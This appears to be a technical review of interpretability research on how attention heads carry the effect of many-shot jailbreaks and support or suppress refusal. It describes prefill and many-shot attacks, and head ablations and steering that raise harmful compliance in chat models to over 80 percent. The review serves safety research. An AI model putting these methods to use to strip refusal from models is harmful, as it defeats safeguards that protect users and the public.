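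Even the Gemma results don't show that attention weights caused the drop in compliance, because the training also adjusted the matrices that determine what each head copies, and that could have caused it instead. A head's weights in a late layer also depend on the residual stream, so the easiest way to keep them constant may be to keep the residual stream constant. In an experiment on sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user's mistaken suggestion, training on attention weights also brought the MLP states and the residual stream closer to their values on the plain prompt. Blocking the resulting change in the residual stream at a single middle layer removed nearly all of the training's effect on the answers.

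Training on outputs or MLP states barely reduced jailbreak compliance in these tests, and output training raised the ClearHarm rate in Gemma-3-4B from 51 to 61 percent. An earlier paper, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025), found large reductions in Gemma 2 27B, where output training lowered the rate from 71.3 to 3.5 percent and training on the residual stream lowered it to 13.5 percent. The weak result for output training may therefore be due to how Gautam and colleagues set it up, so it doesn't establish that attention is the right place to intervene. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani applied seven consistency methods to 108 models deliberately trained to misbehave, and the outcomes varied widely.

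### Facts about a persona

The test most similar to in-context demonstrations used short questions and answers about a person's life, such as their birthplace, job and hobbies. Each fact is harmless, but after enough of them a model may start to answer as that person. This effect grows with the number of examples, as harmful compliance does. However, the model adopts the person's identity and views and isn't asked to help with anything harmful.

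Gautam and colleagues tested 44 personas on Gemma 2 27B, 24 of them harmful figures such as dictators and fictional villains. They trained the model on facts about one dictator only. A judge model classified each reply as adopting the persona or not. It also scored the replies to two moral questions from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The table shows the averages after 32 facts.

| What the training kept constant | Adopts a harmful persona | Safety score, harmful personas | Safety score, benign personas |
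|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 93% | 11 | 90 |
| Attention weights | 49% | 49 | 98 |
| Residual stream | 39% | 69 | 96 |
| MLP states | 0% | 100 | 60 |
| Outputs | 0% | 100 | 100 |

Training on attention weights only partly prevented persona adoption, while training on outputs or MLP states prevented it entirely. Some of the facts' influence may therefore reach the answer without much change in where the heads attend, for instance through the information they copy. But the training may also have failed to keep the attention weights constant. Telling these explanations apart would require measuring how much the heads still attended to the facts after training.

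Training on MLP states ended persona adoption by changing attention. The method updates only the attention heads' parameters, so the MLPs' own parameters stay fixed but the MLPs receive different information. Its success therefore does not show that the cause lies in the MLPs.

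## What removing an attention head shows

Gautam and colleagues lowered compliance by setting the outputs of selected heads to zero. This tests cause more directly than an attention map does, but the result depends on what replaces a head's output and on how the rest of the model responds.

### How head ablation works

To ablate a head on a many-shot prompt, a researcher takes four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt with harmful demonstrations and record the compliance score.
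2. Run it again on the same prompt, but replace the vector that the chosen head adds to the residual stream, either at every position or only at the last one.
3. Leave the other heads in that layer alone, and let all later layers compute as usual from the altered stream.
4. Compare the two scores, and repeat for many requests and many heads.

In the worked example, the compliance score is −3.0 without demonstrations and +2.0 with them. The example now includes two more heads. Head D is a backup that adds 1.0 when the demonstrations are present but Head B's or Head C's contribution is missing, and otherwise adds nothing. Head E adds 2.2 with or without demonstrations, so both scores already include that 2.2.

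| Heads ablated | Score with their no-demonstration outputs | Score with zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| A | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| D | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| E | 2.0 | −0.2 |
| B and C | −1.9 | −1.9 |

Ablation corrects the mistake about Head A, which attends to the demonstrations far more than any other head but hardly affects the score. But it is misleading about other heads. Heads B and C together carry 4.9 of the total effect of 5.0, yet the model still complies when either one is removed, so neither looks necessary. Head E is the only head whose removal alone makes the model refuse, even though it carries nothing from the demonstrations.

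### Choosing a replacement

Zeroing Head E removes a constant push towards compliance that does not depend on the demonstrations. Replacing the head's output with its output from a prompt without demonstrations leaves compliance unchanged, which correctly shows that the head plays no part in how the demonstrations raise compliance.

Zero can also be an unusual input for the later layers. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store, and John gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary". Zeroing heads gave noisy results, perhaps because later parts of the model rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset. The researchers instead used mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average over a set of prompts. This removes the information that varies across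 the set and keeps whatever is constant.

The result can depend on the choice of that set. In the original sentences, one name always appears twice, so an average over them would still preserve the information that a name is repeated, which the model needs for the task. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three different names. Similarly, if every prompt in the set contains harmful demonstrations, Head B's average output still adds about 2.5, so ablating the head changes nothing.

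Resample ablation replaces the head's output with its output on another prompt drawn at random, while counterfactual ablation uses its output on a matched prompt that differs only in the relevant respect. The no-demonstration outputs in the table are a simple case of counterfactual ablation, though prompts with benign demonstrations would be a closer match.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways in which a replacement can harm a model. In deletion, the model loses information about the prompt that later layers needed. In spoofing, the replacement adds misleading information, so that later layers process the prompt as if it were a different one, or receive a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only deletion reflects what the head was contributing. To keep spoofing to a minimum, they replace the output with the constant vector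 that does the least damage:

a* = argmin_a E[L(M(X, a), M(X))]

Here M(X) is the model's normal prediction on prompt X, M(X, a) is its prediction when the head's output is set to a, and L measures how far apart the two are. The damage from the best constant can't exceed that of zero, mean or resample ablation, because zero and the mean are constants, and resampling from unrelated prompts averages the damage over many constants, each of which does at least as much damage as the best one.

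On the task with the two names, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP did 11.1 percent as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7 percent as much as resampling and 33.0 percent as much as mean ablation. Most of the damage measured with the older methods was therefore due to spoofing. Optimal ablation also came closest to counterfactual ablation in how it ranked the components, with a rank correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for zero ablation.

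No formula gives the best constant, so researchers have to search for it. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, uses a typical procedure that starts from the average and adjusts it by gradient descent for up to 1,000 steps. Li and Janson acknowledge that the resulting constant may bring in mechanisms that the model doesn't normally use for the task. The set of prompts matters here too. If they all contain harmful demonstrations, the best constant for Head B is close to the head's usual output, so the head again looks unimportant.

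| Replacement | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Zero | What happens if the head adds nothing? |
| Average over a set of prompts | How much depends on what varies in the head's output across the set? |
| Output on a random prompt | What happens if the head passes on information from an unrelated prompt? |
| Output on a matched prompt | How much does the model lose if the head behaves as it would in the other context? |
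| Best constant | How well can the model do without information from this head about the particular prompt? |

### Good practice with matched prompts

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend matched prompts over zero and mean ablation in most situations, partly because they usually disturb the model less. Matched prompts are also appropriate for studying harmful demonstrations because the total effect is a difference between two contexts.

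Matched prompts usually differ in only a few tokens, so each position in one corresponds to a position in the other. Harmful and benign demonstrations rarely align this way, which makes it hard to replace the head's output position by position. Replacing it only at the last position avoids the problem but misses any effect the head has at earlier positions.

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, tested how much such choices affect the results. They ran a model on an altered prompt and restored one component at a time to its state on the original prompt, which is the reverse of ablation. They altered the prompt either by adding random noise to the vectors for key words or by swapping those words for similar ones. In the name task, the two methods identified different heads.

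The noise seems to have disrupted the heads as well as removing information. Three heads in GPT-2 small, which Wang and colleagues call Name Movers, copy the answer to the end of the sentence. On normal sentences they gave the correct name 0.58 of their attention on average. After a swap they did the same with the names exchanged, but after noise they split their attention between the names, 0.26 to 0.21. Zhang and Nanda therefore recommend swaps. The results also depended on which word they changed. Changing the second mention of the repeated name missed most of the Name Movers, while changing both names where they first appear found all three with almost every method.

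They also give a reason to avoid measuring effects as changes in probability. If an answer has a probability of only 3 percent, a head that pushes against it can lower that by at most 3 points, so the head may go unnoticed. A score difference has no such floor. Their largest model had 6 billion parameters, and they left the comparison with patching in the other direction to later work.

Heads with opposing effects also make it hard to judge whether an explanation is complete. Suppose two heads each add 3 to the compliance score and another subtracts 3. A researcher who found only one of the positive heads would appear to have explained the full net effect of 3. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

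### When other parts of the model make up for the loss

Removing Head B lowers the score by 1.5 instead of 2.5 because Head D becomes active, an effect called self-repair. Removing Head D alone does not change the score, since it is inactive in the normal run. When Heads B and C are both removed, the score is still 1.1 above its level without demonstrations, and Head D accounts for 1.0 of that.

Wang and colleagues found real heads that behave like Head D. When they removed all three Name Movers at once, the model's preference for the correct name fell by only 5 percent. They found eight other heads that helped compensate and named them Backup Name Movers. Four of these attend to names and copy them much as the Name Movers do, although they contribute little when the Name Movers are working.

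Two other heads, the Negative Name Movers, attend to the same names as the Name Movers but lower those names' scores. An attention map would therefore show the same pattern for heads with opposite effects. When the Name Movers were removed, both heads lowered the correct name's score less, and one even began to raise it. *Copy Suppression* (2023) attributes 39 percent of the self-repair to these two heads. They suppress words that earlier heads have promoted, so without the Name Movers they have less to suppress.

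Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the same effect on ordinary text. They define a head's direct effect as the amount that its output adds to the score of the correct next token, leaving aside any response from later layers. Then

self-repair = change in the token's score − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. One study used resample ablation on one head at a time, testing Pythia-1B on a million tokens as well as several other models. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied a lot from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the original effect, so the model did better without the head. Because of this variation, no fixed correction factor could recover a head's true effect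 from an ablation.

Part of the repair comes from normalisation, a step that rescales the residual stream before the model turns it into token scores. Removing a head that agrees with the rest of the model tends to shorten the vector in the stream, and the rescaling then amplifies everything that remains. If S and S′ are the scaling factors before and after the ablation, and nothing else changes,

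new score = (S / S′) · (old score + change in direct effect)

With invented values of 10 for the old score, −0.5 for the lost direct effect and 1.02 for S / S′, the new score is 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average, but they treat this as a rough indication. Zeroing a head can distort the scale especially strongly. In one example, it raised the correct token's score even though the head had been contributing to that score.

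A compliance score is a difference between token scores, and this final rescaling multiplies that difference by a positive number. It can shrink or enlarge the effect of an ablation, but it can't turn a refusal into compliance because it doesn't change the score's sign.

Removing a head can show its real net contribution to the answer even when there is self-repair. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the score, and later neurons respond to its output by subtracting 0.7. Removing the head also removes that response, so the score falls by 0.3, which is the head's net contribution. The other 0.7 counts as self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found that a small number of neurons often produced much of this effect, and that these neurons varied between prompts. Backup heads cause a more serious problem, because they hide a contribution that did reach the answer in the normal run.

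The cause of self-repair is still unclear. Wang and colleagues suggest dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards redundancy. Another possibility is that several heads can perform the same task, and a later one acts only if earlier ones haven't done it. Rushing and Nanda found some support for this. When they gave backup heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally receive, the backups began to copy names too. However, they report anecdotally that induction heads, which are among the obvious candidates for carrying information from demonstrations, don't seem to show self-repair.

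They argue that self-repair hampers the search for important components less than it might seem to, because a few components usually matter far more than the rest and remain visible after partial repair. In the worked example, Head B's effect remains visible in the score, since removing the head still lowers it by 1.5 of the 5.0. But if most requests behave like this one, removing Head B would barely change the compliance rate, because the model complies with or without it. An ablation study that reports only compliance rates could easily miss both heads that matter.

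Removing heads in groups helps, but someone has to choose the groups, and the heads of Llama-3.1-8B form 523,776 pairs alone. Wang and colleagues faced the same problem when they checked their explanation of the name task, which involved 26 heads. They removed the same subset of those heads from the full model and from a reduced model that kept only the 26. If the explanation were complete, the two models should have behaved alike. They did for random subsets and for whole categories of heads, but a targeted search found subsets for which the results differed by up to 87 percent of the original score. The explanation was therefore incomplete, even though the model was small and the task very simple.

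### Removing a head and changing what it reads

Ablation replaces everything that a head copies. Redirection changes only its attention weights, so that the head continues to copy, but from other tokens.

Papers sometimes call both procedures ablation. The head ablation in *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026), for example, makes the chosen heads attend equally to every token up to the current one. In a many-shot prompt, that could increase a head's attention to the demonstrations when a researcher wants to reduce it. In the earlier example with 64 demonstrations, equal attention would put 99.4 percent of a head's attention on them, compared with the 15 percent that Head B normally gives.

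The name task gives a harmless example of how different the results can be, although Wang and colleagues don't make this comparison themselves. Removing the three Name Movers reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 5 percent. In another experiment, they left the Name Movers in place but changed the earlier heads that direct them to the correct name, replacing those heads' outputs with ones from sentences in which the two names had exchanged roles. The score went from 3.55 to −3.16, so the model preferred the wrong name almost as strongly as it had preferred the right one. The backup heads could still find the correct name after the removal, but the swap made the Name Movers attend to the wrong one, and the misleading signal probably reached the backups too.

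Redirecting a head's attention can also raise compliance more than removing the head does. Suppose a model refuses with a compliance score of −3.0, to which one head contributes −1.0. Removing the head raises the score to −2.0, and the model still refuses. If different attention made the same head contribute +2.5, the score would be +0.5 and the model would comply. Neither case involves self-repair.

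In *Attention Is Where You Attack*, Srivastava and Panda (2026) found that refusal survived when they removed the heads most attentive to the system prompt. When they instead redirected attention in the same layers, refusal failed in up to about a third of cases. They attribute the difference to redundancy, arguing that the rest of the model can make up for a missing signal but not for a misleading one.

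The result shows that changing attention in a layer can be harmful even when ablating a head in that layer appears to matter little. It is also direct evidence that attention can affect whether a model refuses. Redundancy is a plausible explanation, given the backup heads in GPT-2 small, but the contrast between the two interventions doesn't establish it by itself. The removed heads may have contributed little to refusal, as in the numerical example above. Redirecting attention across a layer may also affect heads that the ablation left alone, so the two interventions don't necessarily test the same components. The result also doesn't show how harmful demonstrations work, because a model can be vulnerable to an artificial change in attention that demonstrations never produce.

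A fairer comparison would apply both interventions to the same heads. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) uses this design on a harmless task, in which a model reports at which of ten positions someone inserted a concept into its internal states. The researchers first replaced each head's output with its output from a run without the insertion and checked whether accuracy fell. For most heads, this had almost no effect. In the few heads whose replacement lowered accuracy, they then forced all attention at the last token position onto a token associated with one of the ten positions, to test whether the model would report that position.

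Control heads are equally important, because redirecting any large group of heads might change the output. *Gaze Heads* (2026) studies models that describe picture strips. The researchers took 100 heads that track the panel being described and steered the models by forcing those heads to attend to a chosen panel. They compared these heads with heads outside the group, and varied the strength of the intervention to check that the result didn't depend on an extreme setting.

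When the demonstrations are harmful, the most informative way to redirect the heads' attention would be to give them the attention weights they have after matched benign demonstrations, while leaving the information at each position unchanged. If compliance fell, the harmful demonstrations would work at least partly by changing where those heads attend. If it didn't, the heads could still carry the effect through what they copy, and replacing their whole output would be the better test.

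## Head removals in studies of demonstrations, refusal and compliance

Researchers have removed attention heads to study how models imitate demonstrations and how they refuse or answer harmful requests, but they have rarely studied the two together. The work on demonstrations used harmless or incorrect examples, and most of the work on refusal used harmful requests with no examples before them.

### Induction heads

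The last token of a many-shot prompt is part of the marker that opens the assistant's reply. An induction head, which copies what followed earlier occurrences of the current token, would attend from there to the first word of each earlier reply and raise that word's score. It would therefore push the model to begin with "Answer:" or "Sure" if the earlier replies did. This makes induction heads natural candidates for copying the format, and perhaps for producing compliance too.

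Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that induction heads account for most in-context learning. They identify these heads by their behaviour on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise the score of the token it attends to. They suggest that the same heads can also match loosely, so that a word similar to an earlier one leads to a prediction similar to what followed it. The heads would need this looser matching to respond to harmful demonstrations, since the final request usually differs from all the earlier ones.

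"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measures in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In small models without MLPs, removing the induction heads greatly reduced this advantage, and the paper rates the evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning in such models as strong and causal. It rates the evidence for small models with MLPs as medium. The evidence for large models is mainly correlational. For example, in-context learning improves suddenly early in training, just when induction heads form. The paper says that something else could explain these correlations.

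### Demonstrations with false labels

Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023), in *Overthinking the Truth*, studied examples that teach a model to give wrong answers, which are closer to harmful demonstrations. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task, such as judging the sentiment of a sentence. The labels were either all correct or swapped by a fixed rule, which might label every vegetable "sport". They used fourteen datasets and eleven models, three of them trained to follow instructions.

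After 40 false examples, GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, was 28 percentage points less accurate than after 40 correct ones. On tasks with more than two labels, its preference for the specific wrong label that the examples implied doubled as the number of examples grew, so its errors were not just random.

To find out where in the model this happens, Halawi and colleagues used a readout known as the logit lens. It converts the residual stream after any layer ℓ into token scores, as if ℓ were the last layer:

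scores after layer ℓ = W_U · Norm(h_ℓ)

Here h_ℓ is the residual stream at the last position, Norm is the model's final rescaling step, and W_U is the matrix that normally turns the final vector into scores. In the early layers, the readout was about equally accurate after correct and false examples. The two accuracies then diverged sharply, which in GPT-J happened between layers 13 and 14 on all but two datasets. After false examples, accuracy fell in the later layers. All eleven models did better when stopped early, and GPT-J would have done better on all but one dataset if it had stopped after layer 16.

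They then zeroed parts of the late layers in three models. Each cell gives the average accuracy after false examples, followed by the accuracy after correct ones.

| Model | Nothing removed | Late heads | Late MLPs | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 42.0% / 54.2% | 46.1% / 54.1% | 42.9% / 52.5% | 44.6% / 53.7% |
| GPT-J | 37.4% / 65.5% | 47.6% / 64.5% | 38.0% / 65.8% | 47.7% / 64.0% |
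| GPT-NeoX | 45.2% / 61.7% | 44.4% / 60.9% | 44.8% / 56.8% | 46.1% / 62.2% |

In GPT-J, zeroing the late heads had nearly the same effect as zeroing the late layers entirely, while zeroing the MLPs had almost none. But 17 points of the 28-point gap remained without any late heads. Since only attention moves information between positions, earlier heads must have brought in whatever caused the rest. GPT-NeoX doesn't fit this pattern. Zeroing its late heads left the gap at about 16 points, and zeroing its MLPs narrowed the gap only by making the model worse after correct examples.

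Halawi and colleagues next looked for the individual heads behind the errors, which they call false induction heads. Such a head concentrates its attention on the labels of earlier items from the same class as the current one, and makes the model more likely to output those labels. When the current item is "beet", for instance, the head attends to the false label "sport" after earlier vegetables. Removing five of these heads, about 1 percent of the model's heads, closed an average of 38.9 percent of the accuracy gap between correct and false examples across the fourteen datasets, with a negligible effect on accuracy after correct examples. Zeroing every late head in GPT-J reduced the gap by a similar amount, 40 percent.

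This is good evidence that a few heads that visibly attend to the demonstrations can also pass on the demonstrations' influence. However, the search for these heads used a much more specific attention pattern than high attention mass on the demonstrations, and it also considered what the heads copy. The task also suits copying, because the wrong answer is a single word that already appears in the prompt. The answer to a new harmful request usually doesn't appear there, so heads like these could supply its opening words but little of the rest.

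### Choosing heads by their effect

Heads that work differently can have similar attention patterns. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) identified the heads in GPT-J with the largest causal effect on tasks such as naming a country's capital. On prompts with examples, these heads attended most strongly to the answers in the examples, as induction heads might. But several did not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

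Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared the two groups in 12 models with between 70 million and 7 billion parameters. They picked induction heads purely by attention, using repeated random tokens. To pick function-vector heads, they took examples of a task and shuffled the answers, so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on intact examples:

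score = f(shuffled examples, head set to its average)[y] − f(shuffled examples)[y]

Here f(…)[y] is the model's probability for the correct answer y. If the model gives "lait" a probability of 0.05 after shuffled translation examples, and the head's average output raises this to 0.20, the head scores 0.15. The score tests sufficiency, since a high score means the head's output can partly replace the examples.

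The two groups, each the top 2 percent of heads on its own measure, shared no heads in seven of the models and overlapped by 5 to 15 percent in the rest. In most models, though, the heads in each group ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the other group's measure. Removing induction heads could therefore do damage simply because some of them also carry information about the task.

Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and also did the reverse. They removed a head by replacing its output with its average over many tasks, which erases the information about which task the examples show. They tested the models on 19 tasks that they had not used to choose the heads.

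Removing function-vector heads lowered accuracy much more than removing induction heads, especially in the larger models. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads while keeping the function-vector heads had about as little effect as removing random heads. The two groups mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

The function-vector heads had some advantage, because Yin and Steinhardt chose them for their effect on the same kind of question that the test used. Still, the results suggest that a head's induction-style attention to the examples is a poor predictor of whether a larger model depends on that head.

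They also repeated the experiment with the measure that Olsson and colleagues had used, the improvement in prediction between the 50th and the 500th token. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads, though the difference was smaller in larger models. Both papers could therefore be right about the same heads, since they used different measures. A study of harmful demonstrations could run into a similar problem if it measured compliance by how closely the model copies the style of earlier replies.

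Training history may explain why induction heads and function-vector heads resemble each other. Many function-vector heads were induction heads earlier in training, while no head changed in the other direction. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more effective function-vector mechanism.

### Heads that support refusal

None of the models in that comparison had been trained to refuse. In *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) looked for attention heads whose removal makes a chat model answer harmful requests with no demonstrations in the prompt. For each request, they disabled the head that had the largest effect on the model's output probabilities. Compliance rose from 4 to 64 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat and from 27 to 55 percent in Vicuna-7B.

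The chosen head could differ between requests, so these figures alone don't show that a single head supports refusal in general. A version of the method that selected heads for a whole dataset gives better evidence, since disabling the top head raised compliance to 72 percent.

It is less clear that the heads' absence caused the change. Zhou and colleagues disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token so far, so it copied an average of the whole prompt. When they instead shrank its output to almost nothing, the effect was consistently smaller. They concluded that the heads extract features of the request that the model needs in order to refuse. But the averaged output may also have fed later layers false information, which Li and Janson call spoofing. If so, the 64 percent figure overstates how much the refusals depended on those heads.

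Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, chose which heads to remove using the refusal direction, the difference between a model's average residual stream on harmful prompts and on harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues had earlier found that this direction largely controls refusal. In four chat models, Huang and colleagues ranked the heads for each of 50 harmful prompts by the size of their output along this direction and removed up to 200 of the highest-ranked ones.

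Harmful replies became much more common after the researchers removed a moderate number of attention heads. In the paper's Llama-3-8B example, they removed 50 heads, about 5 percent of the model's total, which differs from finding that one head accounts for most of the effect. Their ranking also ignores sign, so a head that pushes against refusal ranks as high as one that pushes equally hard for it. The effects of removing both would partly cancel out, so fewer removals might have been enough if the ranking had taken sign into account.

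The highest-ranked heads wrote less along the refusal direction for several kinds of jailbreak prompt than for the plain requests. This is consistent with these attacks working by weakening those heads, but it is only a correlation, and different attacks weakened different heads.

How much refusal depends on a few heads also seems to result from training. Huang and colleagues trained models with randomly chosen heads switched off at each step, so that no small group could become indispensable. Removing the top heads afterwards weakened refusal less, and the models also resisted jailbreaks better. This fits Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout in training produces backup heads.

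### Heads that favour an answer

To explain compliance after harmful demonstrations, finding heads that push the model towards answering is at least as important as finding heads that push it towards refusing. Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for both kinds in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*. Their prompts contained the opening words of an answer, either inside the user's message or at the start of the assistant's reply. The models usually refused when the words were in the user's message. They complied much more often when the words were in the reply, which works like a prefill attack.

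They shortlisted heads by patching, then zeroed each one on the prompts that led to compliance. They called a head a safety head if zeroing it raised compliance and a continuation head if zeroing it lowered compliance. The table shows compliance rates in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat after they zeroed three heads of each kind. The last column is an average over three random groups.

| Requests | Nothing removed | Without 3 safety heads | Without 3 continuation heads | Without 3 random heads |
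|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench (520) | 16.0% | 34.0% | 11.2% | 15.6% |
| JailbreakBench (100) | 26.0% | 38.0% | 20.0% | 25.0% |
| MaliciousInstruct (100) | 58.0% | 75.0% | 44.0% | 58.0% |

Removing three random heads had almost no effect, so the effects depend on which heads are removed. Their direction is less informative than it looks, because Deng and colleagues had sorted the heads by the same test on the same three datasets. Removing the continuation heads also had fairly small effects. On AdvBench, 70 percent of the original compliance remained, and the drop of six requests on JailbreakBench could be due to chance.

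They conclude that the jailbreak mainly results from competition between the two kinds of head. The removals support only the weaker claim that both kinds affect the outcome. Multiplying the output of three continuation heads by five had a much larger effect, raising compliance on AdvBench to 64.2 percent. This shows what the heads can do when they are far stronger than usual, but the jailbreak itself may not strengthen them at all.

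Zeroing the continuation heads also can't show whether they respond to the position of the opening words. They might push towards an answer equally in both versions of the prompt, as Head E does in the worked example. Replacing their outputs with those from the refused version would settle this.

The shortlist itself is hard to interpret because of an inconsistency in the paper. It describes inserting a head's output from the jailbreak run into the refused run, and scores the head by

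D(P_refused ‖ P_jailbreak) − D(P_refused ‖ P_patched)

where D measures how far apart two sets of output probabilities are. A head with no effect would leave the patched run identical to the refused one, making the second term zero and giving that head the highest possible score. The formula makes sense for the opposite patch, from the refused run into the jailbreak run, and perhaps that is what the researchers did.

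Safety heads can also have different functions in different models. Deng and colleagues asked the models whether requests were harmful, to test recognition of harm separately from refusal. Zeroing safety heads lowered the share of harmful requests that LLaMA-2 recognised from 89.0 to 51.5 percent. In Qwen2.5-7B the share stayed at 97.1 percent, so its safety heads seem to affect refusal without being needed to recognise harm.

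Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they reply. They trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the residual stream and applied it at each token. In several models that often complied with harmful requests, the probe's refusal score was high for much of the reasoning, then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the reply. Those tokens are a fixed sequence that ends the reasoning, so the information that lowers the score there must come from elsewhere in the text.

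The researchers ran the probe on each head's output at that point separately, and called the heads that lowered the score most "refusal suppression heads". After they zeroed about 3 percent of the heads, compliance in the poorly aligned models fell below 10 percent. Before any intervention, two of these models had answered 31 to 32 percent of JailbreakBench requests.

A researcher would look for a similar effect after harmful demonstrations, with heads bringing information from earlier text to the end of the prompt and weakening refusal there. But in these models the earlier text was the model's own reasoning, and the removals don't identify which part of it the heads drew on. Yin, Leong and colleagues list self-repair among the limits of their method. They also list the risk of harming unrelated abilities, because one head's output may serve several purposes.

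### An ablation that adds a signal

The most dramatic result comes from Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, but their intervention is not a removal. They studied Llama-3-8B and Llama-2-7B with several kinds of jailbreak, including many-shot prompts. From about 10,000 attack prompts, they kept only those for which the model refused the plain request and answered the disguised one, which left 176 pairs for Llama-3 and 378 for Llama-2.

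For every head, they worked out which direction in its output would contribute to the refusal direction in a middle layer. They then compared each head's output along its own direction for harmless requests, harmful requests and successful attacks. About 20 heads in each model, which they call compromised heads, responded to plain harmful requests but much less under attack. In a slightly smaller group of heads, the response became stronger under attack.

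They also traced these changes to particular tokens by multiplying each attention weight by a measure of how far the copied information lay along the head's direction. This product is close to α_ij·s_j, described earlier. The tokens of the harmful request affected both groups of heads about equally. The text the attack added lowered the response of the compromised heads and raised that of the others, by a median of about 1.5 standard deviations in each case. An attention map alone might not have shown this difference.

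To test whether the compromised heads cause compliance, Yin, Han and Li gave the models plain harmful requests, which the models almost always refused. They subtracted from each head's output a vector along the direction that supports refusal, a step they call ablation.

| Model | Compliance before | 8 compromised heads | All compromised heads | Same number of random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
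| Llama-3-8B | about 0% | 95.0% | 99.5% | 4.0% |
| Llama-2-7B | about 0% | 81.6% | 83.7% | 10.2% |

Subtracting a vector, like redirecting a head's attention, can change the outcome more than removing the head would, because it can turn a small push towards refusal into a strong push towards compliance. It could produce a push towards compliance even in a head that contributed nothing to the refusal. The experiment therefore shows that pushing these heads against refusal is sufficient for compliance, but not that their normal output was necessary for refusal.

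Yin, Han and Li claim only sufficiency and say that real attacks may also work in other ways. The comparison with random heads makes it unlikely that just any disturbance of this kind would have the same effect. The random heads are not a perfect control, though, because each head received its own vector and the paper's formula doesn't make those vectors equally long, so the compromised heads may simply have received longer ones.

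A more direct test would set the compromised heads' outputs to those from a successful attack while the model processes the plain request. An equally useful test would restore their normal outputs during an attack to see whether the model refuses again. Doing this separately for the many-shot prompts would come close to measuring how much of the demonstrations' effect these heads carry. The existing results are pooled across the different attacks.

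### Why the studies disagree about a few heads

| Study | Demonstrations | How it chose heads | What it did to them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olsson and colleagues | None, mostly ordinary text | Attention and copying on repeated tokens | Removal |
| Halawi and colleagues | Correct or false labels | Attention to labels, and effect on those labels | Removal |
| Yin and Steinhardt | Harmless tasks | Attention, or effect on the answer | Average output |
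| Zhou and colleagues | None | Effect on the model's output | Equal attention, or output near zero |
| Huang and colleagues | None | Output along the refusal direction | Zero |
| Deng and colleagues | None | Patching, then effect on compliance | Zero |
| Yin, Leong and colleagues | None | Effect on a refusal probe | Zero, then rescaling |
| Yin, Han and Li | Many-shot prompts among the attacks used to choose heads | Change in output under attack | Subtraction of a vector |

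None of these experiments removed heads from a model that was complying because of harmful demonstrations. The studies with demonstrations measured accuracy on harmless tasks, and the compliance interventions of Yin, Han and Li used plain requests.

Four of the studies are easier to compare because they tested the same model, the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Zhou and colleagues raised compliance by 60 points by disabling one head. Deng and colleagues raised it by 18 points on AdvBench by zeroing three heads, and Yin, Han and Li raised it by more than 80 points by steering eight away from refusal. Huang and colleagues removed dozens of heads at a time.

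Some of this comes from the choice of heads, since picking the most influential head separately for each request will nearly always produce a larger effect than using the same three heads for all of them. The interventions also differ in strength. A head that attends to everything equally, or writes the opposite of its usual signal, can pass a false signal to later layers, while a head with no output cannot. The starting points differ too. Deng and colleagues began with a prompt that already led to compliance in 16 percent of cases, whereas Yin, Han and Li began with requests the model almost always refused.

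The outcome measure can also exaggerate or hide an effect. The compliance rate changes only for requests whose compliance score was close to zero, so two models could depend equally on a head and show very different changes in compliance. Deng and colleagues judged only the first 32 tokens of each reply, while Zhou and colleagues judged 128, and 32 tokens may be too few to show whether a reply goes on to give real help or turns into a refusal.

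Removing heads can damage the model in ways that hide or exaggerate the effect being studied. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, replies became very short or incoherent after about 200 removals. One of their models, Qwen-7B, increasingly answered that it wasn't sure what the user meant. These answers rose from none of its replies after 50 removals to 36 percent after 150 and 46 percent after 200. A judge that looks only for harmful content would probably count them as safe, which would hide part of the loss of refusal. When removing heads lowers compliance, as in the reasoning models, the same kind of damage would exaggerate the effect. Yin, Leong and colleagues tried to prevent this by rescaling the outputs and by removing no more than 3 percent of the heads when they judged full replies.

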